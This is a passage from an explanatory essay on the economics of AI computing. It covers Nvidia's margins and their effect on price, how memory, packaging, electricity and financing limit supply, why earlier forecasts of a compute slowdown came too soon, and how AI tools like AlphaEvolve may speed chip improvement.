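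Another analyst, Patience (2026), writes in *No Leather Jacket Required* that the smaller cloud companies Nvidia helped finance are having more trouble raising money. That could reduce Nvidia's sales even if no customer switches to another chip. But in a separate note Patience expects very little to change for customers in the short term, since Nvidia has planned its products years ahead and demand doesn't depend on who runs the company. Five days after Huang resigned, Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, 2026). Customers presumably placed most of those orders before he left, so it will take several quarters to see whether they are switching.

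Competition authorities have also examined Nvidia. In September 2025, China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that the company had violated antimonopoly law in connection with its 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. Nvidia has since agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Regulators may want to examine this deal too, because developers also use the platform to run models on rival chips.

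### What would thinner margins be worth?

Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make. At a gross margin of 75%, that cost is a quarter of the price, so the chip sells for $40,000. If competition forces the margin down to 50%, the price falls to $20,000, and a dollar buys twice as much computing even though the chip is the same.

The table converts such price cuts into years of ordinary progress, using Epoch AI's estimate that performance per dollar grows by 49% a year.

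| Gross margin | Price | Computing per dollar | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | $40,000 | 1 | – |
| 60% | $25,000 | 1.6 times | 1.2 years |
| 50% | $20,000 | 2 times | 1.7 years |
| 0% | $10,000 | 4 times | 3.5 years |

Buyers can get this gain only once. After the margin falls to 50%, prices can keep falling at the old pace only if engineers keep improving the chips or making them more cheaply. Even a seller that gave up its entire margin, and so had nothing left for research, could offer no more than a fourfold improvement.

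A faster rate of improvement helps buyers less at first than a one-time price cut, but its benefit grows each year and eventually becomes larger. If performance per dollar grew by 60% a year instead of 49%, buyers would need almost ten years to gain as much as they would from halving the price today.

A lower margin doesn't always mean a lower price, either. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to 71–72% in the quarter to January 2027. If its costs stayed the same, that would mean a price cut of about 12%. But the margin would fall by the same amount if prices stayed the same and costs rose by about 13%, and buyers would gain nothing. Nvidia's costs have been rising, which probably explains at least part of the expected fall.

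### Do high margins pay for better chips?

Nvidia's defenders can argue, much as Schumpeter did, that large profits fund research and reward risk-taking. Nvidia has kept its margins above 70% while releasing new generations of chips quickly, and the GB300 offers more than twice as much computing per dollar as the H100.

If lower profits slowed this progress, a price cut could hurt buyers in the long run. Suppose the price halves, but performance per dollar then grows by 40% a year instead of 49%. Buyers would be better off for about eleven years and worse off afterwards. If growth fell to 25% a year, the advantage would last only about four years.

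Nvidia probably doesn't need such high margins to pay for research. In the quarter to October 2026, its operating expenses, which include research, sales and administration, were $9.2 billion, and it returned three times as much, $28.1 billion, to shareholders. If Nvidia had sold the same products at half the price, its revenue would have been about $58 billion and its gross profit about $29 billion, still three times its operating expenses.

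The argument about incentives is harder to test. Investors might fund fewer risky projects if they expected rivals to take most of the profit. But Nvidia's high margins have also encouraged Google, Amazon and OpenAI to pay for research into their own chips. Some of that research is meant only to avoid Nvidia's prices, and might be unnecessary if Nvidia charged less.

As long as memory and manufacturing capacity are scarce, a price cut would also help AI as a whole less than it would help any single buyer. If suppliers can't make more chips, halving the price leaves AI companies with more money but the same total computing power. They would probably spend the money bidding for the same chips, and Nvidia would have little reason to keep its price low.

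## Can the supply of AI computing keep growing this fast?

Cheaper chips add to the world's AI computing only if suppliers can make more of them. So far they have made many more. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT, it grew about sixfold.

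Epoch AI also sees signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. Rubin brought in $20 billion in the quarter to October 2026, according to Shilov, so later figures should show whether the slowdown was temporary.

### AI as the main customer

Moravec's colleagues bought machines that companies had developed for other customers, and AlexNet ran on gaming cards. Data centres now account for $107.6 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion in quarterly revenue, or 93%, and gaming is only part of the rest.

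Nvidia is one company, and memory is better evidence about the rest of the industry because every phone and computer needs it. In a forecast described in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026), the market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of the available capacity for DRAM (working memory) and NAND (storage).

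Micron said in 2024 that the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips needs about three times as much silicon per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM. When a manufacturer switches factory capacity from ordinary DRAM to high-bandwidth memory, phone and PC makers therefore lose about three gigabytes for every one that AI companies gain.

These are IDC's figures and forecasts for phones and PCs, some of them worked out from its percentage changes:

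| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
| Average smartphone price | $455 | $585 | $682 |
| Smartphones under $200 | 533 million | 285 million | 180 million |
| PCs shipped | 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |

The average price rises partly because cheap phones are disappearing from the market, but IDC also expects every major brand to raise prices by 10–30%. Sales have already begun to fall. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the 22% drop to memory costs.

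IDC expects no relief before the second half of 2028, partly because manufacturers will probably give new capacity to AI and servers first. Analysts also don't expect PC sales to rebound even if demand for AI cools (Hunt, 2026, *Think PC prices are bad now?*).

AI companies also influence which factories get built. Major customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at the memory maker SK Hynix, including ASML's printing machines, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). AI companies now pay for much of the new capacity and ordinary buyers pay more for their devices, whereas in Moravec's account ordinary buyers paid for the progress that benefited AI researchers.

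### The arithmetic of a rising share

AI's computing can grow because the industry produces more or because AI takes more of what it produces:

> growth of AI's computing = growth of the industry's output × growth of AI's share

If AI's share of the industry's computing output rises from 10% to 60% in five years, it grows sixfold, or about 1.43-fold a year. If total output also grows by 50% a year, AI's computing grows 1.5 × 1.43 ≈ 2.15-fold a year.

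But AI's share cannot exceed 100%, so after those five years it can grow by at most another factor of 1.67. At the old pace, it would reach that limit in about 17 months. After that, AI's computing could grow only as fast as the industry, by 50% a year. Over four years, that would multiply AI's computing by 5, compared with 21 at its earlier growth rate.

AI is closer to this point in some parts of the industry than in others. Epoch AI estimated how much of three key inputs went to Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon in 2025. The table also includes IDC's later figure for memory in general, which may include some agreements with other customers.

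| Input | AI's share | Most that a rising share could still add |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | Over 90% | 1.1-fold |
| Advanced packaging | 80–90% or more | 1.1- to 1.25-fold |
| All DRAM and NAND memory | About 50% | 2-fold |
| Advanced logic wafers | About 12% | 8-fold |

Manufacturers cut the calculating part of a chip from silicon discs called logic wafers. Phones, PCs and networking equipment use most of the advanced wafers, so AI companies can still get many more by outbidding other customers. Taking all of them would leave none for new phones, so the practical limit is well below an eightfold increase. The limit on high-bandwidth memory is less strict than the table suggests, because manufacturers can convert production lines that now make ordinary DRAM.

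Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Their computing can grow faster than the total supply because other companies still own or use much of that supply. Epoch AI thinks the top laboratories may hold a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on total chip production.

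Training runs face this limit too. The compute used to train leading language models grows about fivefold a year, twice as fast as the supply of new chips. At these rates, if the largest run needed 1% of the available computing today, the largest run would need all the computing available in less than seven years.

### Packaging and memory

Packaging joins a chip's logic to its memory. In TSMC's main method, CoWoS, the two sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. In late 2024 and early 2025 the four big designers used nearly all of TSMC's capacity for this step, and that capacity limited how many AI chips they could make.

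Industry estimates used by Epoch AI put TSMC's capacity at about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 37,500 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025. Capacity therefore grew about 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025. Cortex Advisory, a consultancy, expects 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, which would be a further 1.7- to 2-fold increase.

At that rate, packaging capacity grows 1.9-fold a year. For AI computing to keep growing 2.5-fold a year, chips must improve enough that each packaged wafer provides about a third more computing than the year before.

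During 2025, memory became scarcer than packaging. The amount of high-bandwidth memory in each chip has risen, from 141 gigabytes in Nvidia's H200 to 288 in its B300. If the supply of this memory doubled, Nvidia could make only about as many B300s as it had made H200s, though each would be faster. Epoch AI found that memory made up 63% of the four designers' spending on chip components by late 2025, up from 52% at the start of 2024.

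American designers also gained memory when the United States restricted sales to China. In December 2024, just before the new restrictions, Samsung shipped an estimated $1.4 billion of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers, almost as much as the world bought in an average month that year. Much of the supply that had been going to China then became available to American companies, but this was a one-time gain. All three big suppliers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027.

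### Electricity and building time

In January 2026 the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts of power (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*). That is about twice as much electricity as New York City uses. A 2025 study by Epoch AI found that the computing power of leading AI supercomputers had grown 2.5-fold a year, while their electricity needs had only doubled each year because newer chips do more work per watt.

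If the world's AI chips followed the same path from 10 gigawatts, they would need 320 gigawatts by the start of 2031. That is about two-thirds of the average electricity consumption of the United States today. Supplying that much is physically possible, but utilities would have to build power stations and power lines much faster than they have for decades.

Companies can build data centres quickly. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since 2024. xAI said that it built the first phase of one record holder, Colossus 1, in 122 days. It ran gas turbines on the site instead of waiting for a full grid connection.

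The grid is much slower. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American power plants finished in 2023 had typically started operating almost five years after applying for a grid connection. Companies can avoid this queue by generating their own power, as xAI did, but turbine makers have long waiting lists too.

Residents can also stop or delay a project. Local officials may refuse permission if enough people object to air pollution, water use or higher electricity bills.

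A company that fails to get permission can often build somewhere else, so the main effect of opposition is probably delay. If every new data centre opened six months late, AI companies would have 37% less new computing at any given time, but the amount would still grow 2.5-fold a year. Opposition lowers the growth rate only while the delays keep getting longer, or if companies run out of suitable places to build.

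### Who pays for it?

According to Epoch AI, capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. A dollar buys about 49% more computing each year, so spending has to grow by about 68% a year for the computing power sold to grow 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, spending would reach $4.7 trillion after three years, or about 4% of the world's economic output, and $13 trillion after five, or more than a tenth. If spending stopped growing, the computing power sold would still grow by about 49% a year, as long as chips kept improving at the same rate.

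Capital spending by the largest cloud companies quadrupled between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and mid-2026, according to Stewart. That is a little over 50% a year. AI has probably taken a growing share of this spending, and that share can't keep rising forever either.

Funding could also limit growth. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, the companies would have to use savings, borrow or sell shares, so growth would depend on outside investors as well as on the companies' own plans.

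Borrowing also spreads the risk to lenders. The Bank of England has warned that if AI companies' share prices fell sharply, losses on their debts could threaten financial stability.

Some of the financing is circular, such as when a chipmaker helps pay for a customer's data centre and the customer spends the money on that chipmaker's chips. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers had reached a combined $540 billion by November, according to Shilov. If a customer Nvidia has financed can't earn enough from AI, Nvidia can lose both the money it put in and future sales to that customer.

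Stewart reports an Epoch AI estimate that demand for tokens has so far been growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. But lenders need customers to pay enough for those tokens to cover the cost of the chips. If lenders lose confidence that this will happen, chip orders could fall within months, well before memory or electricity runs short. The chips already in data centres would keep working, so most of the computing power available for AI would remain, but less would be added each year.

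### Why earlier forecasts of a slowdown came too soon

People have predicted such limits before. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest AI projects had doubled every three and a half months since 2012, growing almost elevenfold a year. Ryan Carey of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute replied that computing per dollar was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly, so the trend relied on companies spending more. *On AI and Compute*, a forum post from March 2019, used his analysis to estimate that even Google and Amazon could sustain the trend for only about two and a half more years.

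Carey was right that such fast growth couldn't last. On that trend, a project would have used 10^25 FLOP by early 2020, but GPT-4, which took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, came out only in 2023. Growth slowed only to about fivefold a year, though, which was still far faster than the price of computing was falling. The post also correctly predicted that there would be a project of this size within five years even if growth slowed.

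In 2022 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also predicted a slowdown. A large model released in 2020 had used 600,000 times as much computing as the breakthrough model of 2012. CSET wrote that growth at this rate "cannot be sustained for long" because training was expensive, AI chips were in limited supply, and the many processors working on one model were hard to coordinate.

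A 600,000-fold increase in eight years is about 5.3-fold a year. Training compute for leading language models is still growing about fivefold a year, so growth has barely slowed, although CSET thought a slowdown might already have begun. CSET was right that better algorithms would contribute a lot, but their contribution came on top of the growth in computing instead of replacing it.

All three obstacles were real, but companies found ways around them. The 2019 post compared the cost of training with Google's research budget of just over $20 billion, and assumed that AI would have to displace other research. After ChatGPT's release, investors treated data centres as a way to earn money, so budgets could grow far beyond what any company spends on research. Faster links between chips made large training runs easier to coordinate.

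One reader of the 2019 post replied that chip manufacturers would build more factories if buyers were willing to pay enough. Manufacturers did build more, and AI companies also took a larger share of what the existing factories made.

These failed forecasts are a good reason to distrust anyone who names the year growth will stop. But AI companies can't get around the limits indefinitely by taking a larger share of components and spending more. They already take more than 90% of high-bandwidth memory, which leaves little room to increase their share. Annual spending could grow a hundredfold from a few billion dollars, but the same growth from $1 trillion would take up most of the world's output.

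### Can AI speed up its own supply of chips?

AI can also increase the supply of computing by improving chips and the software that runs on them. In 2025 Google DeepMind published results from AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose programs and automatic tests select the best ones. AlphaEvolve found a better way to assign jobs to the computers in Google's data centres, which frees an average of 0.7% of the company's computing. It also simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future version of the TPU, Google's AI chip.

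AlphaEvolve sped up one important routine used in training Google's Gemini models by 23%. This cut total training time by only 1%, because the routine took up about a twentieth of that time.

These gains are small compared with the growth in supply. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the supply of computing grows by 0.7% in about three days. AI agents have become much better at programming since then, so the gains are probably larger now. But large training runs already reach 30–50% of their chips' peak speed, so even perfect software could get only two to three times as much computing out of the same chips.

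Results in chip design are more disputed. Google researchers reported in the journal *Nature* in 2021 that an AI system could arrange the main blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that takes engineers months. Google has used the method for several generations of TPUs. Andrew Kahng and other chip-design researchers later tested a version of it and found that existing methods often did better. Google replied that Kahng's group had skipped an essential part of the system's training.

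Even if AI designs chips very quickly, factories still have to make them. According to Epoch AI, the logic for an AI chip comes out of the factory about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and packaging takes place about 8 weeks before it ships. Before production starts, engineers also have to make and test prototypes. Suppose a new generation takes 12 months to design and another 12 to test and bring into production. Even if AI cut the design time to zero, new generations would arrive only twice as fast.

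New factories take even longer. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. It builds faster in Taiwan, but it still needs machines from ASML and other suppliers, which have to expand their own production first. AI may help engineers plan a factory or find the cause of faulty chips, but they still have to run wafers through hundreds of steps to test a change, which takes months.

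AI is therefore likely to increase the computing power of each wafer well before it increases the number of wafers. If AI doubled the yearly gain per wafer from about a third to two-thirds, total computing power would grow about 3.1-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, provided that memory kept up.
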